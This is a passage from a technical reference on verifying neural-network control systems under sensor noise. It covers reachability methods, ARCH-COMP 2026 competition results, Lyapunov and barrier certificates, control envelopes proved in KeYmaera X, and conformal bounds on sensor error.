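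This calculation treats x and u as independent, so it allows for a state of 1.1 that the policy reads as 0.8. But the error is at most 0.1, so a state of 1.1 gives a reading of at least 1.0. Substituting the policy into the plant before computing any ranges keeps the link:

next x = 1.1x − 0.6(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.6v.

This gives a next state between 0.39 and 0.61. The difference grows quickly over further steps:

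| Step | Range, x and u independent | Width | Range, link kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 to 1.100 | 0.20 | 0.900 to 1.100 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.270 to 0.730 | 0.46 | 0.390 to 0.610 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.201 to 0.701 | 0.90 | 0.135 to 0.365 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −0.702 to 0.952 | 1.65 | 0.008 to 0.243 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −1.403 to 1.528 | 2.93 | −0.056 to 0.181 | 0.24 |

If w is the current width, the independent calculation gives a next width of 1.7w + 0.12, which grows without limit. The factor 1.7 is the sum of the plant's 1.1 and the policy's 0.6, although the policy counteracts the plant. With the link, the next width is 0.5w + 0.12, which settles at 0.24. If the deviation must stay below 1.2, the independent calculation proves safety for three steps and then returns "unknown", although the loop is safe.

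### Zonotopes and Taylor models

For a linear policy, one line of algebra keeps the link. For a neural network, tools need a way to describe sets that records which quantities depend on each other. A zonotope does this with shared symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. In the example, let x = 1 + 0.1a and v = 0.1b. Then

next x = 1.1(1 + 0.1a) − 0.6(1 + 0.1a + 0.1b) = 0.5 + 0.05a − 0.06b.

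The symbol a appears in both the state and the action, so most of it cancels. The next reading has a new error and therefore a new symbol c:

x after two steps = 0.25 + 0.025a − 0.03b − 0.06c.

The width is twice the sum of the coefficients' sizes, or 0.23, as in the table.

A ReLU neuron that is on for some states in the set and off for others also adds a symbol. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5, so the tool writes the output as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e, where e is a new symbol. The output still depends on z and therefore on everything that z depends on. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) carries such linear dependencies across the whole loop, and then extends the method to polynomial ones. Adding linear equations between the symbols gives constrained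 zonotopes. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses them to compute exact reachable sets for linear plants, as well as over-approximations that take less computation.

Taylor models handle plants with curved equations. They describe a quantity as a polynomial plus a small interval for the error. For example, if x lies between −0.4 and −0.3 and d is its distance from the midpoint, then

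sin x = −0.3429 + 0.9394d, give or take 0.0005.

The formula still contains d, so d can cancel against other terms later. The error interval grows faster than the range. If the range is ten times as wide around the same midpoint, the error can reach about 0.06, more than 100 times as much.

A tool can also keep the link within a step by bounding the next state directly. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this for a quadrotor with six state variables. The method maximises a weighted sum of the next state's variables, with the policy's output written into the formula. Each choice of weights gives one flat side of a set that encloses every possible next state, and the next step starts from that set.

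The shape of the set matters because state variables also depend on each other. TORA, a common benchmark, is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside. If the small effect of the weight is ignored, the cart's position and speed trace a circle at one radian per second, so a square set of states rotates without growing. If a tool encloses the rotated square in an upright box once a second, the box becomes 1.38 times as wide each time and is about 640 times its original width after 20 seconds. The benchmark's starting ranges are 0.1 wide and its safe ranges are 4 wide, so the box would leave the safe region long before then.

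### Splitting the start set

When the computed set grows too large, a tool can divide the start set and analyse each piece separately. In the worked example, cutting the start range into ten pieces, with x and u still treated as independent, reduces the combined span after one step from 0.46 to 0.244. This helps only briefly, because the noise adds width at every step. Even a start at exactly 1.0 spreads to widths of 0.12, 0.32, 0.67 and 1.26 over the next four steps. With noisy readings, the tool must therefore keep splitting the set at later steps or track how the action depends on the state.

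Splitting works better against the error from curved equations, because halving a range cuts the error of a linear approximation to about a quarter. But halving the range of each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables would produce 4,096 pieces to check.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound from the network to the whole loop. The method lays out all time steps as one graph, with a copy of the policy and the plant's equations for each step. It then propagates linear bounds through the whole graph, so a term from the first state can still cancel at the last step. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm can split a neuron in any copy of the policy or a state variable at any time step, so it doesn't have to divide the start set.

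### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from the goal or the unsafe set and finds which earlier states lead there. With noise, the states that must lead there differ from those that may. Suppose the worked example must reach a state of at most 0.6 after one step. From a state x, the next state is between 0.5x − 0.06 and 0.5x + 0.06. Every state up to 1.08 therefore reaches the goal whatever the error, while states between 1.08 and 1.32 reach it only if the error is favourable. A start at 1.1 is in the second range, so the reach requirement fails.

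To prove a reach requirement, a verifier needs states that must reach the goal, so its approximation can omit some of those states but can't include any others. To prove an avoid requirement, it needs every state that may reach the unsafe set, so its approximation can include extra states.

The FaBRIC strategy by Akinwande and colleagues computes both kinds of set. For the avoid part, it encodes the policy and the plant as an integer program and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the next state can be unsafe. These values form a loose box, because the bounds on the plant and policy have to hold over the whole operating range. The algorithm then computes new bounds that only have to hold inside the box, solves the problem again, and repeats until the box stops shrinking noticeably. On a model of a rotating aircraft, the final box had less than 1/2,900 of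 the volume of the set an earlier method produced.

For the reach part, the best of their three algorithms samples points from the larger set and tests which always reach the goal. It fits a box among the successful points, then uses forward reachability to prove that every state in the box succeeds, including those it did not sample.

FaBRIC runs forwards from the start set for at least three quarters of the time and backwards from the goal or the unsafe set for the rest, then compares the sets where they meet. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controller of each system. A forward run checks both parts of the requirement at once, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

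| System | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude (a rotating aircraft) | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

FaBRIC is 3.7 times as fast on the car, where only the last three of 50 steps run backwards. For the aircraft, it saves time only if the engineer needs just the avoid part. On TORA, the backward steps add more work than they save. An engineer would probably do best to start with a forward run and add backward steps if that run is slow or inconclusive.

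### ARCH-COMP 2026

The main comparison of closed-loop tools is an annual friendly competition at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. It runs the tools on the same hardware but does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmarks.

CORA encloses the reachable states in polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with products of symbols. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, is very fast but was entered in only five benchmarks. It also assumes that the policy updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and this assumption changes the verdict on a pendulum.

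The table shows the verdicts and times in seconds for nine of the benchmarks, including two controllers for the double pendulum. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU policy | Stay in a safe box for 20 s | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 65.6 |
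| Unicycle | Reach a target within 10 s | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 |
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | Reach and hold an altitude, 5 s | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Stay in a safe box for 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Stay in a smaller box for 0.4 s | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | violated, 0.4 |
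| Airplane | Stay within limits for 2 s | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |
| CartPole | Balance a pole by 8 s and hold it to 10 s | proved for a smaller start set, 227 | unknown | – |

The labels on the double pendulum controllers are misleading, because the "more robust" controller fails a stricter requirement than the one the other controller passes. The "more robust" controller and the airplane controller both fail from the corner of the start set where every uncertain variable has its highest value, so it is worth simulating a few runs from the corners before attempting a proof. CORA and JuliaReach also recompute a failing run with sets, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors.

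No tool is best on every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor property about a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach, which had to split the start set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach did not split this start set and could prove the property only after each start range was reduced to a hundredth of its width. But CORA failed on the double pendulum problem that the other two solved. The times also slightly understate the effort involved, because CORA's developers tuned its settings for every benchmark and JuliaReach's settings differ from one problem to the next. An engineer with a new system can expect to spend time choosing settings too.

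Spacecraft docking has remained unsolved for another year. The spacecraft's speed may not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance from its target. The controller appears to comply in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved form of the speed limit. A thin margin probably contributes. In the worst corner of the start set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved the property with the range of starting speeds halved, which leaves a much larger margin.

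CartPole is difficult for another reason, which is the number of control steps. Its policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor, and each step can add some excess. CORA succeeded only after its developers cut each of the four start ranges to 40% of its width, so the proof covers 2.6% of the original volume. Teuber and colleagues similarly observe that the efficiency of closed-loop methods depends heavily on the plant and the range of inputs.

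A "proved" verdict can cover less than the requirement, as it does for VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Pilots can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations, and the requirement covers every sequence of choices. The tools instead fix one choice at each step, using one of two rules: take the middle acceleration, or take the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach prove one of the four starting cases under both rules. These proofs don't cover other sequences of choices, and the worst choice at one step may not be the worst over ten steps, because it can also change the next advisory.

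Since last year, the tools have mostly improved in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. The verdicts of the four returning tools are essentially unchanged, but JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Small controllers and perfect sensors

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Pensieve, the streaming controller, has about twice as many inputs, and its larger version has nearly as many neurons. The plants are also easier to describe than an internet path, because their equations fit on a few lines and don't include competing traffic.

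For a controller with noisy measurements, the benchmarks' size is a smaller limitation than their assumption that the policy receives the true state of the plant. The cruise control proof, for example, assumes that the controller receives the exact distance to the car in front. The Unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance, but it acts on the car's acceleration and is at most 0.0001. None of the "proved" verdicts in the table therefore covers sensor error.

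The methods themselves can handle noise, as the worked example shows, but noise makes the problem harder. If all 12 of the quadrotor's state variables were measured with error at each of its 50 control steps, the problem would gain 600 unknown values. The computed set, already too large for JuliaReach, would grow further.

A robustness proof for the network can reduce the number of unknown values. Suppose a verifier has proved that a measurement error of up to ε never changes the action by more than d anywhere in the operating range. The noisy action then equals the action for the true state plus a disturbance of at most d. A closed-loop tool can add that disturbance to the action and leave the policy's input exact, as long as the reachable set stays inside the operating range. The quadrotor's policy has three outputs, so this would add 150 unknown values instead of 600.

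In the worked example, d is 0.06 and the widths are exactly the same as before. For a neural policy the widths will usually be larger, because d has to cover the steepest part of the range and the tool applies it everywhere. The approach fails for a policy like the CMARS one that jumps from 3 units of capacity to 29. For that policy, d would be at least 26 of the 30 units, and the tool could prove almost nothing with a disturbance that large.

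## Proving safety and stability without a time limit

The CartPole proof covers 500 control steps, or ten seconds. A controller that acts at the same rate for a year makes about 1.6 billion decisions. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* gives the example of a flight lasting several hours, for which a guarantee of a few seconds is little use. Proofs without a time limit instead rely on an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside, so they have to cover only one control step.

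### Lyapunov functions

Let g(x) be the state one control step after x, with the policy and the plant combined. The usual tool for finding an invariant set is a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number, much like an energy, that falls as the loop runs. For a target state x*, Li and colleagues list these conditions on an invariant set S:

- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S;
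- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with a constant κ > 0.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state approaches the target. Without noise, the k = 0.6 loop from the start of this reference has g(x) = 0.5x. With V(x) = |x|, V halves at every step, so κ is 0.5.

The region of attraction contains all starting states from which the loop converges to the target. S is a certified part of this region, which may be larger. V also helps to find S, because if V falls everywhere in the level set where V(x) < ρ, no trajectory can leave that set. If the set also contains no unsafe states, V proves both stability and safety.

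For continuous-time plants, the last condition instead limits the rate of change of V: ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x), where f gives the plant's motion. α,β-CROWN can bound the gradient ∇V the same way it bounds a network's output.

### From a level set to a box

Verifiers search boxes, whereas level sets are usually curved. Older methods prove that V falls everywhere in a box B, then take the largest level set that fits inside. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replace this with a single condition for every x in B:

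either V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

States outside the level set satisfy the second alternative automatically. From any state inside it, the next state is still in the box and has a lower V, so the part of the level set inside B is invariant. The condition combines the policy, the plant and two copies of V in one formula, which the verifier bounds and splits like any other. The tool repeats the check with different values of ρ to find the largest one for which the condition holds.

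In their example, a two-dimensional plant moves 10% closer to the target at every step, V is the squared distance, and the box runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The older method certifies a circle with an area of 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole box, which has an area of 4. For a six-variable quadrotor, the new condition made the proof possible. When Yang and colleagues required V to fall throughout the box, a gradient search kept finding violations during training.

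Verification is difficult near the target, where V and its decrease both approach zero and even a slightly loose bound fails. Many tools therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, point out that such a proof can establish only practical stability, meaning that the loop ends up near the target but may not converge to it. This limitation matters little for a controller with noisy readings, since noise prevents exact convergence anyway.

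In continuous time, Li and colleagues use two levels, c₁ < c₂, and require V to decrease only where its value is between them. Wherever the outer level set touches a face of the box, the motion must not point out of the box. Every trajectory that starts in the outer set then enters the inner one within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ seconds. If κ is 0.1 per second and c₂ is 100 times c₁, this limit is 46 seconds.

### Barrier functions

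Some loops only have to stay safe and need not settle anywhere. A barrier function h is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Its condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)  wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. The margin h may shrink while it is large, but the permitted rate falls to zero at the boundary. As a query over a surrounding box, the condition becomes "either the inequality holds or h(x) < 0".

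The discrete-time version is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α at most 1. For the noisy k = 2.0 loop with a safety limit of 25ε, we can use h(x) = 25ε − |x|. The next deviation is at most 0.9|x| + 2ε, so the next value of h is at least 0.9h(x) + 0.5ε. The condition therefore holds with α = 0.1, and every trajectory that starts within the 25ε limit stays within it forever, even if it starts outside the 20ε band.

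The condition for a *control* barrier function is weaker because it only requires some permitted action to satisfy the inequality. Proving this condition shows that a safe action exists in every safe state, but not that the network outputs one.

### Certified systems and regions

Yang and colleagues report these verification times for their trained controllers. The third column gives the number of inputs to V, which include estimation errors when the policy does not receive the full state.

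| System | Policy receives | Inputs of V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Path tracking (a simple car) | Full state | 2 | 39 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 h |

They also found that an earlier tool had skipped parts of the box when checking a six-variable aircraft. The corrected version could not certify the aircraft. An engineer who relies on a certificate should therefore confirm that the pieces cover the whole box.

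The choice of V strongly affects the size of the certified region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms of V on two systems with two state variables each and trained every combination five times. Of the 60 runs, 59 produced a certificate within the 15-minute limit. They then enlarged each box ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring failed the check. The table gives the average certified areas for three forms. PLNet is a network whose structure keeps V between two fixed multiples of the squared distance to the target.

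| Form of V | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, enlarged box | Path tracking, original box | Path tracking, enlarged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |

V falls throughout the original pendulum box, which has an area of 576, except in the excluded centre. The certified region covers only 23% of the box with PLNet and 7% with an ordinary network, because the method still uses the largest level set of V inside the box. When the level sets fit the box poorly, much of the area where V falls stays uncertified. On path tracking, the quadratic form gave by far the largest region after enlargement and took about half as long in total as PLNet, so it is a sensible first choice.

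These pendulum results are also for an easy version of the problem, because the motor can exert about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum. In their angle-only test, Yang and colleagues limited the motor to a third of gravity's largest torque, which is too little to lift the pendulum directly upright.

A certified region of attraction can be smaller than the true one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The Lyapunov function V decreases over a larger set than the certified level set, which the paper takes as evidence of a larger region of attraction. This evidence is weak because a trajectory can start where V decreases and still leave that set.

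### Lyapunov functions with noisy readings

With noisy readings, a loop that sits exactly at the target can be pushed off it, so V cannot fall everywhere. In the k = 0.6 loop, next x = 0.5x − 0.6v, and therefore

|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.6ε.

The right-hand side is smaller than |x| only when |x| exceeds 1.2ε. Outside the band |x| ≤ 1.2ε, the deviation therefore shrinks regardless of the noise, and the distance to the band falls by at least half at every step. Inside the band, the deviation may grow, but never past 0.5 · 1.2ε + 0.6ε = 1.2ε. The system is therefore guaranteed to converge to a small invariant set around the target rather than the target itself.

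Li and colleagues give a general version for a bounded disturbance w. It lets V rise by an amount ψ(w), which never exceeds ν:

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

Suppose this condition holds throughout the level set for every permitted w, and the next state always stays in the box. The level set is then invariant if ν/κ ≤ ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + ν is at most ρ. For k = 0.6 and V = |x|, κ is 0.5 and ν is 0.6ε, so ν/κ is again 1.2ε. For k = 2.0, κ is 0.1 and ν is 2ε, so ν/κ is 20ε. If the deviation must stay below 15ε, no suitable level exists for the k = 2.0 loop.

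Each measurement error becomes an extra input to the query. The 12-variable quadrotor in the last section would need 12 extra inputs, compared with 600 for a 50-step reachability calculation. But V must satisfy the inequality for every error, which *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes as significantly more demanding for both training and verification. The quadrotor query would also have 24 inputs in total, three times as many as the largest query in the table above.

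### Input-to-state stability

Input-to-state stability describes the same behaviour without fixing the noise bound in advance. It limits the deviation to the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest disturbance so far. For k = 0.6,

|xₜ| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 1.2 · (largest |v| so far).

For k = 2.0, the two constants are 0.9 and 20. If the readings are exact, the second term is zero and the loop converges to the target.

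This form is useful because real noise occasionally exceeds any practical bound. If an engineer sets ε at five standard deviations of normally distributed noise, the error in a single reading exceeds ε with a probability of about one in 1.7 million, or about 18 times a year for a sensor read once a second. Input-to-state stability covers these errors, while a proof that assumes |v| ≤ ε at every step does not. One error of 2ε moves the k = 0.6 loop from the edge of its band to at most 1.8ε, and the excess halves at each later step. For a neural policy, the inequality holds only inside the certified region, so the gap between the noise band and the edge of that region determines how large an error the loop can tolerate.

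### Controllers that see only sensor outputs

The noisy examples so far give the policy a reading of every state variable. A pendulum controller with only an angle sensor has to infer the speed. Yang and colleagues add an observer, a second network φ that keeps an estimate x̂ of the full state:

next x̂ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0).

Here f is the plant model, y is the sensor output, and h(x̂) is the output predicted from the estimate (h is no longer a barrier function). The first term moves the estimate forward, and the other two correct it when y differs from h(x̂). If the estimate is exact, the correction is zero and the estimate stays exact.

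V then depends on both the state x and the estimation error e = x̂ − x, which doubles its number of inputs. Its level set limits the initial estimation error as well as the initial state, so a controller that starts in a safe position with a poor estimate may be outside the guarantee. The policy receives both y and x̂, so it can respond differently to two true states with the same estimate.

The two output-feedback results in the table were the first certificates of this kind for neural controllers. Both assume an exact sensor and uncertainty only in the starting conditions. With noise, the estimation error no longer fades to zero. For example, two angle readings taken 0.05 seconds apart, each wrong by up to ε, give a speed estimate wrong by up to 40ε per second. Averaging over more readings reduces this error but delays the response. A noise certificate for the lidar quadrotor would need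 an input for each ray's error, or 14 inputs in total.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) keeps the same observer arrangement but trains the networks to be easier to verify. Li and colleagues report that this training made a planar quadrotor's controller five times faster to verify. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) outlines another approach, in which the controller is a recurrent network with its own memory, and matrix inequalities prove that a quadratic V decreases.

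In *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026) replace the network with interpolation between recorded data points. Their controller brings the output within a chosen distance of the target and keeps it there, but the proof requires noise-free data. They tested noisy measurements only in simulation.

### Checking a network against a proved envelope

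For some systems, control engineers have already worked out which actions are safe. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, reuses that work in four steps:

1. An engineer writes a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, usually leaving several to choose from.
2. The engineer proves in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, that every controller that obeys the envelope stays safe forever.
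3. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the state and the action.
4. A verifier checks that the network's action satisfies the formula at every state in the invariant set from the proof.

The last step needs only the network, because the proof in KeYmaera X has already dealt with the plant. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car at a position p > 0 that must never reach zero. Its controller sets the velocity v at least every T seconds. The envelope requires p + Tv > 0, so the network has to satisfy

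p > 0  implies  p + T·π(p) > 0.

Suppose the network instead receives a reading p̂ that is wrong by up to ε. For readings above ε, it must satisfy p̂ − ε + T·π(p̂) > 0. For lower readings, the car may already be arbitrarily close to zero, so the network must not reverse at all. The safety proof stays the same, and only the condition on the network becomes stricter.

Most network verifiers cannot handle the squared terms, such as the speed squared in a stopping distance, or the long combinations of "and" and "or" found in realistic envelopes. Teuber and colleagues built Mosaic to handle both. It first replaces each curve with straight-line bounds and divides the input range so that the verifier never explores the same region twice. In their aircraft study, this produced about 19,000 queries, compared with up to 39 trillion from a simple expansion of the formula. A counterexample to a linear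 query may be a false alarm, but a ReLU network is exactly linear in a region around each counterexample. An SMT solver can therefore check the original curved condition there, which makes the method sound and complete.

The aircraft study covers networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, each with six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues checked how the networks handle intruder aircraft in level flight after each of eight possible previous advisories, leaving out "clear of conflict" advice. They proved two cases safe over unlimited time, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their counterexample regions (between 5,259 and 49,428 per case) took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. When the intruder was not in level flight,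 a partial search also found violations in the two cases that had passed.

### The highway car

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car that follows another on a single lane. The envelope allows for the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can. With the network's car at x₁ and speed v₁, the other at x₂ and speed v₂, and a car length L, braking is enough to avoid a collision if

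x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2b₂).

Here b₁ is the braking that the network's car can always achieve, and b₂ is the strongest braking of the car in front. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, so that each needs 90 metres to stop. To hold its speed for one more second before braking, the network's car needs an extra gap of 30 metres. If it might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 22.5 metres. The study assumes exact readings, but the same formula can be used to calculate the extra gap needed when readings are noisy. If the front car's speed reading may be 1 metre per second too high, the gap must grow by about another 6 metres.

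The safety proof succeeded, but both trained networks failed the check. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. The training simulator rarely made the front car brake hard. Of 1,000 tests in which the front car braked hard and the network's car had the weakest brakes, 996 ended in a crash, although every test started from a state where braking in time would have prevented it. A runtime monitor built from the same envelope prevented all the crashes by replacing unsafe actions with braking.

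The second network, trained with frequent emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 tests. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from one input in each region produced 8,713 crashes when the front car braked. From 40 of these starting states, the controlled car crashed even if it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these 40 crashes, and they disappeared with a finer one.

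The simulator also implemented "brake" differently from the written specification. In the networks supplied with the case study, the action lowered a reference speed by 5, so a car driving at 10 with a reference speed of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with direct braking instead, because a proof about the specified action would not have applied to the supplied networks.

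### The cost of a certificate

Lyapunov certificates cover smaller systems than reachability does. CORA proved a five-second property of a 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, whereas the stability proof for a six-variable quadrotor took over an hour. The search for V can also fail on a good controller, because each failure rules out only one candidate. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), earlier methods could typically only refine a controller and V that already nearly worked.

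Most of the effort in using an envelope is expert labour. KeYmaera X checks all eight proofs in the car study in about three minutes, but someone first had to write the model and find the invariants. An envelope is easier to reuse than a Lyapunov function, which depends on the particular policy. The car proof leaves reaction time, car length and braking strength as symbols, so it also covers other cars, and only the network check has to be repeated after the network is retrained.

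An envelope can cover a networked system if an engineer assumes a worst case for the link. Suppose a video player downloads four-second segments over a link that never falls below 300 kilobits per second. The rule "choose bitrate r only if 4r/300 is at most the number of seconds in the buffer" ensures that the player never stalls if the buffer starts with at least four seconds. The lowest bitrate is then always permitted, and every download leaves at least four seconds in the buffer. Checking a policy like Pensieve against this rule takes one query per bitrate and a single copy of the neural network.

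The rule requires 16 seconds in the buffer to permit 1,200 kilobits per second, and more than 57 seconds to permit 4,300. A policy trained for picture quality would almost certainly violate it. Assuming a minimum link speed of 1,000 kilobits per second lowers the buffer needed for 4,300 to about 17 seconds, but the guarantee no longer holds if the link drops below that minimum.

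## Cameras, estimators, delays and lost packets

Every noise proof so far assumes the bound ε is known and allows each error to have any value up to it. In a real system, an engineer has to find ε from sensor data. Some errors also persist from one reading to the next, and the policy may have to act on an old reading or none. If the model of this measurement chain is wrong, even a correct proof does not apply to the real system.

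### Estimating ε from sensor data

Engineers measure a sensor's error by recording its readings alongside those of a more accurate reference, such as a motion-capture system, and subtracting one from the other. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no finite bound ε covers them all. With the common choice of ε = 3σ, 0.27% of readings have errors that exceed the bound. At ten readings a second, that happens about once every 37 seconds, and a five-second run has a 12.6% chance of at least one such error.

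| Noise bound | Readings outside it | Average time between failures at 10 readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.27% | 37 seconds |
| 4σ | 0.0063% | 26 minutes |
| 5σ | 0.000057% | 2 days |
| 6σ | 0.0000002% | 1.6 years |

Doubling the bound extends the time before an error exceeds it from seconds to years only if the errors are still normally distributed that far out. Engineers can rarely confirm this from data, because 10,000 readings contain on average less than one error beyond 4σ. Glitches such as the false jump in the InnoCube satellite's wheel speed don't follow the normal distribution, so an engineer has to bound them separately or filter them out.

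Conformal prediction is a way to get a bound from data without assuming a distribution. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the rule: sort N recorded errors from smallest to largest and use the one at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error stays within this bound with a probability of at least 1 − α, because it is equally likely to take any place in the order. With 1,500 errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 1,426th smallest. The rule assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. It also needs at least 1/α − 1 errors, so matching the 0.27% of a 3σ bound takes 370 and matching 5σ takes about 1.7 million.

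### Errors that persist

Consecutive readings from one run are usually not exchangeable, because each error resembles the one before. One workaround is to apply the rule separately at each time step, across many runs, and divide α among the steps. For a run of 90 steps and a total α of 5%, each step gets 0.056%, so the engineer needs at least 1,799 recorded runs. Geng and colleagues instead reduce each run to a single number, its largest error. Whole runs are exchangeable if they start under the same random conditions, even if the errors within them are not.

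In the proof itself, correlation can help. Take the noisy loop with k = 2.0 from the start of this reference, where alternating errors of ε cause a deviation of 20ε but a constant error causes only 1.05ε. If the engineer knows that at most 0.1ε of the error varies freely and the remaining 0.9ε is a constant bias, the largest long-run deviation is

1.05 · 0.9ε + 20 · 0.1ε ≈ 2.9ε.

A zonotope tool can represent the bias with one symbol shared across all steps and each free error with a new symbol. This is valid only if the bias stays constant for the whole run. If the bias drifts, the model must also limit how fast it can change.

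Policies that receive a history of readings need the same care. Jang and colleagues represent the state by the last n outputs and the last n − 1 actions, which together determine it for many plants, instead of using an estimator. A faulty reading then stays in the policy's input for n decisions. When the congestion controller Aurora uses three intervals of history, each faulty interval affects three decisions. A verifier that chooses new errors for all nine inputs at every decision allows the same past reading to be wrong by a different amount each time, which no real sensor could produce.

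### State estimators

Many policies receive an estimate of the state instead of raw readings. Like the observer in the last section, an estimator predicts the next state and corrects the prediction with each reading. For the plant next x = 1.1x + u, a simple estimator is

next x̂ = 1.1x̂ + u + L(y − x̂),

where x̂ is the estimate, y = x + v is the reading and L is the strength of the correction. Subtracting the plant's equation gives the estimation error e = x̂ − x:

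next e = (1.1 − L)e + Lv.

The Kalman filter, the standard estimator, sets L to minimize the mean squared error. Kaur, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator* that the filter is optimal for linear systems with white Gaussian noise of known mean and variance. In this example, L settles at about 0.19. With L = 0.2, independent reading errors with standard deviation σ produce an estimation error with standard deviation 0.46σ, but a constant reading error of ε produces an estimation error of 0.2ε/(1 − 0.9) = 2ε. An engineer who tests the filter with white noise alone would therefore choose a bound that is far too small.

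For nonlinear systems, Kaur and colleagues find that extensions of the Kalman filter are either suboptimal or infeasible to compute, and that neural estimators had lacked guarantees of stability and convergence. They use input-to-state stability, which the last section applied to the whole loop, to analyse a recurrent network's estimation error.

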